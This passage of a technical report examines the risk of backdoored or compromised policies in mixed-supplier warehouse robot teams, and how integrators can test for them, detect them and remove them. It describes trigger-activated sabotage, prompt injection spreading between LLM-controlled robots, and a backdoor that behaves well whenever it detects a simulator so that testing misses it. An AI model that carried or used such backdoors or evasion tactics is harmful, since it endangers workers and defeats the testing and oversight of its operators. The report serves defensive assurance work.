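| 5 | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 49.4% |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 41.3% |
| 3 | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 86.1% |
| 3 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 69.9% |

The dormant backdoor lowered the eight-agent VDN team's win rate by about two percentage points. A tester would need roughly 2,200 games with each version of the team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The MAPPO teams did somewhat better once the backdoor was active, though a win rate of 18.4% is still poor. Their win rates also fell more while it was dormant, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

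Fang and colleagues looked at replays to see what the sound teammates did wrong. The backdoored agent left the main fight but stayed within sight of the others. Some teammates moved into poor positions, which exposed the rest to enemy fire. A sound team normally concentrates its fire and kills the enemy units one by one, but during the attack the teammates spread their fire, moved more and shot less. All of them died, and the backdoored agent died last.

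In the eight-agent games, the backdoored agent misbehaved for only 20 steps, but its team could not get back any units that died. In Pursuit, a chasing game in which eight agents try to surround ten fugitives and nobody dies, most of the agents without the backdoor were also slow to recover after the attack ended, because they were in the wrong places.

For a warehouse, the fall in reward is probably a better guide than the win rate. A game has only one winner, so a moderate loss of strength can turn nearly every win into a defeat, but a warehouse that works half as well still delivers half its crates. Even so, the reward fell by about half, which is four times the backdoored agent's one-eighth share of the team. Some of the excess would arise in any battle, because a team with fewer shooters kills more slowly and takes more damage. The replays suggest that misled teammates also account for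 some of it, but they don't show how much.

### A missing teammate or a misleading one

An older study helps to separate the two. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (not the group behind *Fox in the Henhouse*) simulated an attacker who takes over one agent after training and chooses its moves. Their most damaging attack, which intervened when the agent's choice of action mattered most, cut the team's reward by about 33% in a navigation task, 85% to 87% in a game of deception, and 84% to 89.6% in three-a-side StarCraft. The attacker did about as well without access to any agent's policy.

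They also tried a crude attack, in which the agent made random, uncharacteristic moves at random times. In StarCraft, doing this for half of the steps reduced the team's wins from 95.5% to 6.5% or less, and doing it all the time reduced them to zero. The more sophisticated attacks could do little better. A team of three in an even fight needs every member, so it loses whether the bad agent attacks cleverly or just plays badly. The same is probably true of the three-agent teams in *BLAST*, so their defeats are weak evidence that the bad agent misled its teammates.

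In the navigation task, which is more informative, three agents try to cover three landmarks. The normal team covered an average of 1.61 landmarks at any time. Assuming each agent contributed equally, the average would have been about 1.07 if the bad agent had covered nothing and the other two had performed as before. When the attacker controlled the bad agent throughout, the average was between 0.49 and 0.69, so the other two agents lost roughly a third to a half of their own performance.

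In one replay, the bad agent left its landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate spent the rest of the game standing between two empty landmarks. In other games, the bad agent went to a landmark that a teammate was already covering. In StarCraft, the bad agent sometimes drew a teammate into opening fire and then ran away.

In the navigation task, random moves did about as much damage as deliberate attacks when they happened at every step. Skill mattered more when the attacker interfered less often. With interference in a quarter of the steps, the team covered 1.31 landmarks under random moves and 1.01 under an attack designed to mislead the teammates. A broken robot may therefore harm its team as much as a malicious one, but it is probably easier to notice.

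### Teammates that compensate

Sound teammates can also make up for a bad one. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this cooperative resistance. They study teams that learn to raise their reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In the warehouse, the safety cost might be a count of near misses. Let Q be the safety cost the team can expect after a given set of actions. A small change v in the sound agents' actions is cooperative resistance if

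∇Q · v < 0

where ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to those agents' actions. In other words, the change lowers the expected cost. If one robot drifts towards the middle of an aisle, for example, an oncoming robot can move closer to the shelves.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is right at its safety limit, the sound agents can change their actions to cancel a small increase in cost caused by the compromised agents, provided that the sound agents' actions affect the cost at all. The proof doesn't guarantee that trained robots will find such a change, and it covers only small deviations.

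They also derive a ceiling on the harm that an attacker can do in one step by tampering with some agents' sensor readings:

increase in expected safety cost ≤ 2m²εLc [ p + γ/(1 − γ) ]

Here m is the number of compromised agents, ε is the largest change the attacker can make to a reading, and L is how sharply the agents' actions respond to such changes. c is the most that one agent can influence the safety cost, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount on later costs. The ceiling doubles when ε doubles and quadruples when m doubles.

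This matters when one supplier's policy runs on several robots. If the warehouse runs policy B on three robots and B is bad, then m is 3 and the ceiling is nine times as high as for one robot. The actual harm may grow much more slowly. In a simulated manipulation task with six agents, the safety cost for one training method rose from 66.1 to 106.5 with one agent under attack, 126.4 with two and 129.8 with three. The formula also doesn't directly apply to a supplied policy, because a malicious policy can output any action, with no equivalent of a small ε to limit it.

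In experiments with another training method, an attack on three of the six agents raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. An operator who tracked only deliveries would have seen slightly better performance than usual.

How well a team performs in ordinary operation is also a poor predictor of how it will cope with one very bad member. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 simulated tests on groups of quadrotors, robot hands, traffic signals and power-grid controllers. They disturbed either every agent slightly or one agent more strongly. Teams that performed well undisturbed usually coped with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. How well a team coped with a small disturbance to every agent was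 also a poor predictor of how well it coped with a large disturbance to one agent.

In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings that an integrator may never see affected the results more than the choice of training method did. One of these settings is parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same network. It made teams less robust on average, although it helped in some tasks where the agents were alike. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy comes to depend on every other agent following it too. If so, a warehouse robot running policy A may have learned to rely on seven other robots running A.

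The same study distinguishes robustness, which is performance during a disturbance, from resilience, which is performance after it ends, starting from the state it left behind. The two were only weakly related when disturbances were large. The slow recovery in Pursuit is a failure of resilience. Similarly, after an operator switches off a bad robot, the other seven may be in the wrong aisles and may be bad at getting back to the right ones.

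### Instructions that pass between robots

Robots that run on language models often coordinate in ordinary sentences, so a teammate's message can work as an instruction. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who talks to only one robot in a team. The teams patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted hazardous cargo. Unsafe behaviour spread through the robots' own messages. For example, patrol robots left their assigned zones, and hospital robots switched on cameras in private areas. In the fastest case, the unsafe behaviour reached every robot in three rounds.

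"Obedience" reached 1.00, which means that the first robot carried out every request it had accepted from the attacker, though it may have refused others. "Infectiousness" reached 0.90, but this is a weighted score for how well the behaviour spread, not the share of robots that succumbed. Both figures are best cases for the attacker. Much of the testing used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, because it matches the standard of the voice system on a commercial four-legged robot. Other tests used several newer models, including GPT-5.1.

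A backdoored policy could send such messages itself, so a malicious supplier might not need to communicate with the robots. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

Instructions can also spread between robots without any messages. In some systems, a single request gives a language model every robot's observations, and the model returns an action for each robot. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, added malicious text to one robot's observations in a simulated kitchen, as if the robot had read it on a sign on the counter. The text also affected its teammates' actions. Making a separate request for each robot made the attack less successful but did not stop it, perhaps because the parts of the system that plan the work and check whether it is finished still read a shared record.

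The study used only one model and five runs for each version of the attack. The researchers also inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so a real sign would probably work less often.

In earlier work on software agents, malicious prompts have also spread from agent to agent by copying themselves, by persisting in memory and through repeated communication, according to the review in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026). How far an attack spreads can depend on which agents communicate with each other.

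There is also good evidence that a team can withstand one bad member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked teams of language models to rank items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking of the items and told it to sabotage the team. After four rounds of discussion and a majority vote, the teams' rankings were hardly any worse than usual.

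The researchers hypothesize that the models tend to compromise, which dilutes an extreme opinion. Compromise also dilutes good opinions. When one member had the correct answers, the team did worse than that member would have done alone, even when the others knew who the expert was. Larger teams wasted more of the expert's knowledge.

These results may differ from Huang and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A saboteur in a ranking task has one vote, and nothing happens until the team has voted. A robot's movements take effect at once, so its teammates can't outvote it when it blocks an aisle. The members of a ranking team can also judge a bad suggestion against what they already know about survival, whereas a robot told that an aisle has closed may have no way to check. Dilution may therefore protect shared decisions, such as which order to pack first, but do little for decisions that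 each robot makes and carries out alone.

### What makes a team fragile

Redundancy is the most obvious protection. If seven robots can do the work of eight, the team loses little when one stops doing its share. This fits the results in *BLAST*, where the triggered VDN teams lost 86% of their reward with three agents and about 49% with five or eight, although the battles also differed in other ways. Spare robots help only if they don't fail together, and eight warehouse robots running copies of the same backdoored policy are all vulnerable to the same trigger.

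Coupling is how much the members' tasks depend on one another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, slightly altered agents' observations so that the agents disagreed about their surroundings. They tested this in two versions of a food-gathering game, an ordinary one and a tightly coupled one in which every agent must act on a piece of food at the same moment. With three agents and the same moderate disturbance, games took 104% longer in the tightly coupled version and 52% longer in the ordinary one. Under the heaviest disturbance, the increase was smaller in the tightly coupled version (227%, compared with 286% in the ordinary one), probably because those games were already reaching their time limit.

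The attack also reduced the performance of simulated warehouse robots. It disturbed the agents' observations rather than adding a bad agent to the team, but a bad agent can cause the same kind of disagreement by sending different reports to different teammates. Two robots that must lift a pallet together are much more vulnerable to such disagreement than two robots that each carry a crate.

Memory can prolong the harm. The policies in *BLAST* keep information from earlier steps, so a teammate's odd behaviour can still influence them after it stops, and a language model's stored notes can preserve a malicious instruction even longer. But a robot also needs some memory to detect a teammate's repeated failures. The evidence on memory is weaker than the evidence on redundancy or coupling, because these experiments were not designed to isolate its effect on how a team responds to a bad member.

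Robots that adapt more to their teammates are better able to cover for them, but they are also easier to mislead. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues saw agents adapt both too much and too little. The agent that dithered between two landmarks reacted too much to its teammate. In the deception game, an agent carried on as if nothing had happened after its partner abandoned its post. No single change in how much the agents adapt would have fixed both failures. Both agents lacked experience with a partner that behaves badly.

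### From games to robots

Mistakes are harder to recover from in StarCraft than in most warehouses, because an enemy exploits every gap, dead units stay dead and nobody can pause the battle. A warehouse usually has no opponent, and its staff can stop the robots and start again. The win rates in *BLAST* therefore probably overstate how completely one bad robot would disrupt a warehouse's work. However, they don't reflect the danger of collisions, which do no damage to StarCraft units but might injure someone when two loaded robots are involved.

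The games show that one policy can make others perform worse even when their software is intact, and the replays show some of the ways this happens. Neither can be used to estimate the failure rate of a particular fleet. Gong and colleagues also note that research on language-model robots has no shared benchmark.

The learned teams in *BLAST* and the 2022 study also consisted of agents that had trained together, unlike policies A to D. Those policies may depend on one another less, which would make them harder to mislead, but they may also be worse at covering for a member that fails, even if their conventions don't clash.

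## Testing a policy that cannot be opened

An integrator can learn a good deal about a policy without seeing inside it, either by sending it observations and recording the actions it returns or by running it on simulated robots and watching the whole team. This black-box testing is the only kind available for policy D, which is hosted. For B and C, the integrator can also use detectors that read the weights, but it still has to run the policies because it can rarely tell from the weights alone how a robot will behave at a junction.

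### What clean runs establish

Suppose a team fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A bad team can therefore pass a short test by luck. To claim that p is below some limit p₀, the integrator needs so many runs that a team right at the limit would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

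(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs, n is 29,956. If none of those runs fails, the integrator can claim with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than the limit. A good approximation for n is 3/p₀. A single failure raises the required number of runs considerably, as the last column shows.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
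|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 runs | 299 | about 470 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If each run lasts an hour, 29,956 runs take almost three and a half years, so integrators do most of this testing in simulators. The limit is not very strict either. In a warehouse that never closes, one failure in 10,000 hours is about one every 14 months, which may be acceptable if the failure blocks an aisle but not if it injures someone.

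The claim holds only if the runs are independent, the policies stay the same throughout, and the test conditions resemble those in deployment. Replaying one simulated morning 30,000 times gives little more evidence than running it once, and a hosted policy may change between the first run and the last.

Many learned teams would fail this test quickly. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) trained small teams on four simple games and ran them 25,000 times per game from random starting positions. It counted a run as a failure if it scored more than two standard deviations below the team's own average. Between 0% and 5.6% of runs failed, depending on the game and the training method. At 5.6%, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 52 runs.

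### Testing 165 mixes

The bound applies to one team, and the warehouse's four policies can form 165 different mixes. Testing each one to the same standard takes 165 × 29,956 runs, or about 4.9 million. If a simulator can simulate an hour of work in one minute, the tests would take more than nine years on one machine or three and a half days on a thousand. Policy D appears in 120 of the mixes, and its supplier's servers may not accept queries as fast as the simulations would send them.

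Each of the 165 claims also has its own 5% risk of error. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the integrator needs about 81,000 clean runs per mix, or 13.4 million in total.

Picking a mix at random for each run and stopping after 29,956 clean runs requires fewer runs, but it supports a claim only about the average failure rate across mixes. If one mix failed in 1% of its runs and the other 164 never failed, the average would be about 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

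The alternative is to skip some mixes, and every way of doing so relies on an assumption.

| Mixes tested | Number | Clean runs needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with only one policy | 4 | about 120,000 | Policies that work with copies of themselves also work with each other |
| Even splits between two policies | 6 | about 180,000 | Two policies cause the most trouble when each runs on four robots |
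| Teams with one or two policies | 46 | about 1.4 million | No failure needs three different policies |
| Teams with at least five robots on A | 20 | about 600,000 | The warehouse never runs any other mix |

The first assumption is the weakest, since a team of eight As and a team of eight Bs may both run smoothly even though they pass on opposite sides. An even split is a good test for this fault because 16 of the 28 possible pairs then have clashing conventions, compared with 7 when a single robot runs B. But a lone B might cause a different problem if the seven As have learned to rely on every teammate behaving like A.

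The last row is the most attractive because the operator can make its assumption true by having the fleet software refuse any other mix. The operator should also test teams of seven, since a robot will eventually break down. Without a rule restricting the allowed mixes, teams of seven add another 120 mixes.

The figure of 165 assumes that the robots are interchangeable. If robot 3 has an older camera or always starts from the far charger, it matters which robot runs which policy, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible assignments.

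Skipping conditions that look easy is also risky. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which an agent succeeded at a difficult task and failed at an easier one, so a team that copes with the busiest shift may still fail on a quiet one. Li and colleagues found that testing with one kind of disturbance cannot replace testing with another.

### Why random tests miss a deliberate trigger

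Whoever plants a backdoor decides when it will activate, so how often it activates in testing is a poor guide to how often it will activate in use. A robot team could complete 29,956 test runs without a failure and then fail every time the haulage firm's robot makes a certain series of moves in the loading bay.

Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five moves by a nearby robot, which at each step can go forward, back, left or right, or stop. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences, so a random one has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being the trigger. By the same formula as before, a tester needs about 9,400 random sequences for a 95% chance of including the trigger. There are 9,765,625 possible ten-move sequences, so finding a ten-move trigger with the same probability takes about 29 million random sequences. At one move per second, the tests take 13 hours of simulated time for the five-move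 trigger and about nine years for the ten-move trigger.

These figures assume that the windows are independent, that every move is equally likely, that the trigger works every time and that the tester notices when it does. They also assume that the tester knows that the trigger is a sequence of moves and knows its length. Most departures from these assumptions make the search harder. If the trigger works 34% of the time, as in one of the Pong experiments with a malicious training partner, the five-move search needs about 27,000 windows. If the trigger instead works every time but in only one of 50 places, the search needs about 470,000.

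Ordinary traffic is a much worse way to search than random movement because an attacker can pick moves that robots seldom make, such as reversing in mid-aisle. If each of the five moves makes up 2% of normal driving, and they occur independently, the tester needs about 940 million windows.

### Searches that learn from each test

A tester can also use the result of each run to choose the next test. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims for such work: finding any failure at all (falsification), finding the failure most likely to happen in practice, and estimating how often failures happen. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows how good the search is at finding them.

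A genetic search, one of the simplest kinds, imitates natural selection. The version that Gross and colleagues used tries 200 random starting arrangements, keeps the two that led to the lowest scores, and combines and slightly alters them to produce the next 200. The search needs a simulator that can start from any chosen arrangement and score each run.

Genetic search for failures can use a filter to skip starting positions that seem unlikely to lead to failures before running them. Agents trained on a shared reward should predict roughly the same reward, so if one predicts 100 points and another predicts 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. In one game, genetic search with this filter found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs (23%), while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 (5%). In another game, the starting positions had little effect on the outcome, so the filter had little basis for choosing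 among them.

The filter needs each agent's estimate of future reward, which a hosted policy doesn't normally reveal. Even if every supplier provided one, the estimates might disagree simply because the suppliers used different reward scales.

Adaptive stress testing replaces the genetic search with a learned adversary. Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship whose collision-avoidance module was a black box. Their adversary steered two other ships, choosing up to five new waypoints for each, with turns limited to 30 degrees. It lost points when those ships stayed far from the ship under test or changed course abruptly, which pushed it towards collisions that could plausibly happen at sea.

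After training, the adversary caused the ship to collide in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had practised on. Two adversaries without memory caused collisions in 58 and 54. The module's developer can study the 68 recorded collisions, but these figures are not accident rates, because other ships don't normally try to cause a collision. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable.

This approach suits a team with several suppliers. Each supplier can provide its module in compiled form, which hides the internal workings, and the simulator passes data between modules at fixed times. The tester needs to control the surrounding traffic and measure distances, but doesn't need anyone's source code. Sitorus and colleagues also report that they could make a trained adversary effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance module, so an integrator may not have to start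 again whenever a supplier issues an update.

### Searches for hidden triggers

The same idea can uncover backdoors. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to find moves that made a suspect policy fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaced this training with tree search. The program tries a move by the other agent, simulates what follows and measures how much reward the suspect policy loses. It then concentrates on variations of the most damaging moves and extends them into longer sequences, while still trying some moves at random.

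The table shows how often each method found a working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. The first two tasks are races between simulated walking robots, and the other three involve policies that manage a mobile phone network.

| Task | Random search | Trained adversary | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
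| Phone network, backdoor activates readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor activates sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor rarely activates | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Tree search found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. Random search did surprisingly well on the four-legged robots, probably because their range of movement is limited. The comparison slightly understates the trained adversary's performance. It reached about 80% on the humanoid task in its original study, which used three times as many episodes.

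The search needs a simulator, control of the other agent, a measure of harm, and some signal that it is getting closer to a trigger. If the first three moves of a trigger already make the policy perform slightly worse, the search can build on them. If nothing happens until the whole sequence is complete, as with a combination lock, the search does little better than random moves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. Repeating it with new random choices helps if a miss was bad luck, but does little if an incomplete trigger has no effect.

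*PolicyCleanse* concedes that attackers who design around its method can weaken it, but argues that doing so would make their backdoors less effective and less stealthy. Methods that spread tests evenly across the possible conditions can also miss a deliberate trigger. Adaptive random testing, a well-known example, assumes that failures form continuous regions, according to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. That is reasonable for slippery floors, since a robot that skids at 1.9 metres per second will probably skid at 2, but a trigger can be a single point with normal behaviour all around it.

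### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Once a search has found a failure, the operator will want to know how often to expect it. Plain random testing needs many runs to estimate this. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is a million runs, far more than the 29,956 needed to show that the rate is below a limit.

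Importance sampling reduces the cost by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and then correcting for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × (w₁f₁ + … + w_N f_N)

Here N is the number of runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the probability of run i's conditions in normal use divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in 1 run out of 1,000, a tenth of wet runs end in a collision, and dry runs never do. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes the floor wet in half of the test runs, so each collision gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. In 1,000 test runs, about 50 end in a collision, and 50/1,000 × 1/500 gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Reaching 10% accuracy takes about 1,900 runs this way, compared with a million if the floor is wet only as often as in normal operation.

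The method works only if the test has some chance of sampling every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. In practice, a very small chance isn't enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with language models, explains that when the test samples an important kind of failure too rarely, a few runs get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. If collisions also happen when two robots lose radio contact, and the test never simulates that, the estimate will be precise but too low.

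*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies importance sampling to simulated racing cars and to a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. In such cases engineers can assign a probability to gusts or sensor errors, but they can't assign one to a deliberate trigger, because it depends on when the attacker chooses to act. Importance sampling therefore can't estimate the risk from a dishonest supplier, though it can estimate the risk from accidental hazards such as wet floors. Ranking failures by likelihood has the same drawback, since it may put an attacker's trigger last.

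### From the simulator to the warehouse floor

All of this evidence describes the simulator. To apply it to the warehouse, the integrator needs to know how far the two differ. If no event's probability differs between them by more than d, then

failure rate in the warehouse ≤ failure rate in the simulator + d

To claim a real failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the integrator must therefore know that d is also below 1 in 10,000. Measuring d that precisely would take about as many real runs as the simulator was supposed to save.

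Test results in simulation can differ greatly from results on physical robots. The *Robot Collapse* attacks, for example, worked far less often on a physical arm than in simulation. The simulator overstated the danger in that case, but simulators can also understate it, especially for a team tuned under ideal conditions.

Simulated camera images usually look slightly different from real ones, and a backdoor could exploit this by making the policy behave well whenever its images look simulated. No amount of simulated testing would then reveal the problem. An easy partial check would be to feed the policy recorded images from the real warehouse and compare its actions with those it takes in matching simulated scenes.

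Some physical testing is therefore necessary, and the integrator should focus it where it is most informative. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that first trains a model to predict which situations will cause failures, then corrects the predictions as results arrive from the system under test. A warehouse operator could more simply repeat the worst simulated failures at low speed with unloaded robots. The operator could also run the real team in normal conditions. After 299 hours without a failure, or about twelve and a half days of continuous operation, the operator could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 hours without relying on a simulator.

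### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no feasible search can find every backdoor. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems would take any computer too long to solve.

Their theorem concerns classifiers, which take one input and return one label. A malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can alter any input slightly and get whatever label they want. Someone without the key can query both the original and the backdoored version and still not find, in any feasible time, a single input on which they differ. For certain training methods, no feasible test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved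 a similar result for a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The theorem shows that backdoors this well hidden can exist, but it doesn't imply that most real ones are, and the ones in the table above clearly weren't.

How well a backdoor can be hidden also depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Such examples may be difficult to find, and the proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Even so, it suggests that the best-hidden backdoors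 are mainly a risk from whoever runs the training, such as a supplier or contractor.

The black-box theorem probably extends to robot policies, because a policy also turns an input, its history, into an output at each step. Using such a backdoor on a robot could be harder, because the attacker has to get a small, exact change into what the robot senses, and camera noise might spoil it. Radio messages and barcodes carry exact data, so they are more exposed to this attack.

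The bound on clean runs still holds under the theorem, because if nobody can find an input on which the two versions differ, the backdoored one is just as reliable in ordinary operation. The integrator can still make a sound claim about accidents, but that claim doesn't cover an attacker who holds the key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to guard against backdoors without detecting them. The 2022 paper suggests having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly, though such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself. The customer would also have to supply or check the random numbers used in training, because some of the paper's backdoors can be planted by tampering with those numbers alone. This approach works best when the supplier only rents out computing power, and is much harder when the customer is paying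 for expertise in how to train.

Another option is to add random noise to every input in the hope of disrupting the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence with mathematical guarantees that only requires querying the model. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two answers. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. An error in the program's answer to 20 + 30 doesn't affect the result, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

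This works because the answers to different addition questions are related in known ways. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct outputs are close to linear functions, polynomials and certain other simple functions. It also proves that no such method can work efficiently for every kind of data.

The guarantees don't carry over directly to robot teams. The best action for a robot in an aisle is unlikely to be a simple function of its camera images, and there may be more than one good action. If half of the answers are "pass on the left" and half are "pass on the right", their average is to drive straight ahead. The risk of failure also grows with each action. A defence that fails on 1 action in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent actions. A smaller part of the policy, such as one that estimates distance from a few sensor readings,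 might be simple enough to protect this way.

### A test plan for the warehouse

The integrator should define failure for the whole team before it sees any results. In the warehouse, a run might fail if any robot touches a person, a shelf or another robot, if an aisle stays blocked for more than a minute, or if the team delivers fewer than 80 crates in an hour instead of its usual 96. The limits should be fixed numbers or come from a team running only policy A. If they were based on the mixed team's own average, a mix that always performs badly would seldom fail.

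A poor definition of failure can make testing useless. In two of the games that Gross and colleagues studied, every recorded run met the built-in conditions for ending the game, so counting those conditions as failures would have made all the testing methods look equally good. Average scores can also mislead. In one game, the runs their searches picked had average scores 10% to 29% higher than those from random testing, yet the failure rate rose from 8.6% to between 13.2% and 25%.

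Each policy should then run alone, with one robot in an otherwise empty warehouse. This takes little effort, and 299 runs without a failure are enough to screen out policies that fail more than once in 100. The test doesn't measure teamwork, but a policy that fails it doesn't need further testing.

The next tests cover the mixes. If the fleet software keeps at least five robots on A, there are 20 mixes to test, and the runs should include breakdowns and lost connections. Cross-play scores, which measure performance with unfamiliar partners, help to show which mixes need extra attention.

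The search for failures needs its own budget, set in advance. The integrator can test the search by planting triggers in copies of policy A and counting how many it finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, a clean result for policy B is weak evidence that B has no triggers of that kind, and no evidence about better-hidden ones. Running the search on an unmodified copy of A shows how often it raises false alarms.

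The integrator should record the exact version of every policy and adapter, the simulator's version and settings, the mixes and conditions tested, and every failure, including any that someone later explained away. These records become evidence in the assurance case, the argument that the team is safe enough to use. They also show how much retesting an update requires. Under the five-robot rule, 10 of the 20 mixes include policy C, so a new version of C requires about 300,000 new runs before the old claim applies again.

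## Inspecting and repairing a policy when its weights are supplied

An integrator that has a policy's weights can read the numbers that pass between the network's layers, compare the weights with another model's, and change the policy's own weights. In the warehouse, the integrator can do this for A, B and C, but not for D, which is hosted.

Many published defences depend on access to the weights. Gong and colleagues list seven security measures for the models inside robots, and six of them need it. But those six mostly make a model more robust to disturbed inputs or flawed training, and finding a backdoor takes other methods.

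### Comparing the policy with a known original

The easiest check is to compare the network's design with the published one that the supplier says it used. This can reveal a backdoor that sits in an extra component instead of in the weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, regard such a backdoor as fairly easy to spot, because the supplier would have to justify any departure from a well-known design. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoors in finished models that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020.

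If the supplier started from a public model, the integrator can download the original and subtract its weights:

ΔW = W(supplied) − W(original)

ΔW contains everything the supplier changed. Reese and colleagues say that backdoors are significantly easier to detect when this difference can be examined. However, the original may have a backdoor of its own even if ΔW is harmless.

Without an original, the integrator can use software that scans the weights for statistical patterns associated with backdoors. The software usually learns these patterns from example policies, some clean and some deliberately poisoned. It is fast because it never runs the policy, but it works much less well on large networks than on small ones.

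TrojAI held three contests for detectors of backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Among entries that met a set standard, the average scores in the three contests were 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950.

The third contest, which most resembles a warehouse setting, used a simulated wheeled robot. The programme's triggers for this robot included other moving objects that flanked or tailed it. Detectors correctly judged about 94% of the policies with lower success rates but only 84% of those with the highest, so a supplier's best policies may be the hardest to check.

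The programme had much less success with language models. In an October 2024 contest on models trained to follow instructions, the detectors scored below 0.6. That is discouraging for vision-language-action policies, which usually include a large language model.

### Looking for outliers inside the network

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activations. If a policy treats triggered observations differently, those observations may produce unusual activations even when they look ordinary to a person.

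To use activation clustering, the integrator feeds recorded observations to the policy and saves the activations from the layer just before the output. A program reduces each list to a few numbers and divides the results into two groups, in the hope that one group will contain the triggered observations. Spectral scoring instead finds the direction v in which the activations vary most, and gives each observation the score

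score = [ (x − m) · v ]²

where x is the observation's activations and m is the average over all observations. A high score marks an outlier.

Fang and colleagues tried both methods on the backdoored agent in their eight-agent StarCraft team, using 28,000 clean observations and 950 triggered ones. Neither method separated the triggered observations from the clean ones. The two groups that one method produced didn't correspond to clean and triggered observations, and the other method's outlier scores had roughly the same spread for both kinds.

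An integrator would have an even harder task, because both methods can find triggered observations only if the recordings contain some, and recordings of ordinary warehouse work may contain none. A clean result before deployment is therefore weak evidence that the policy has no backdoor. The methods may be more useful after an incident, when the operator has recordings of a robot misbehaving.

### Detectors for vision-language-action models

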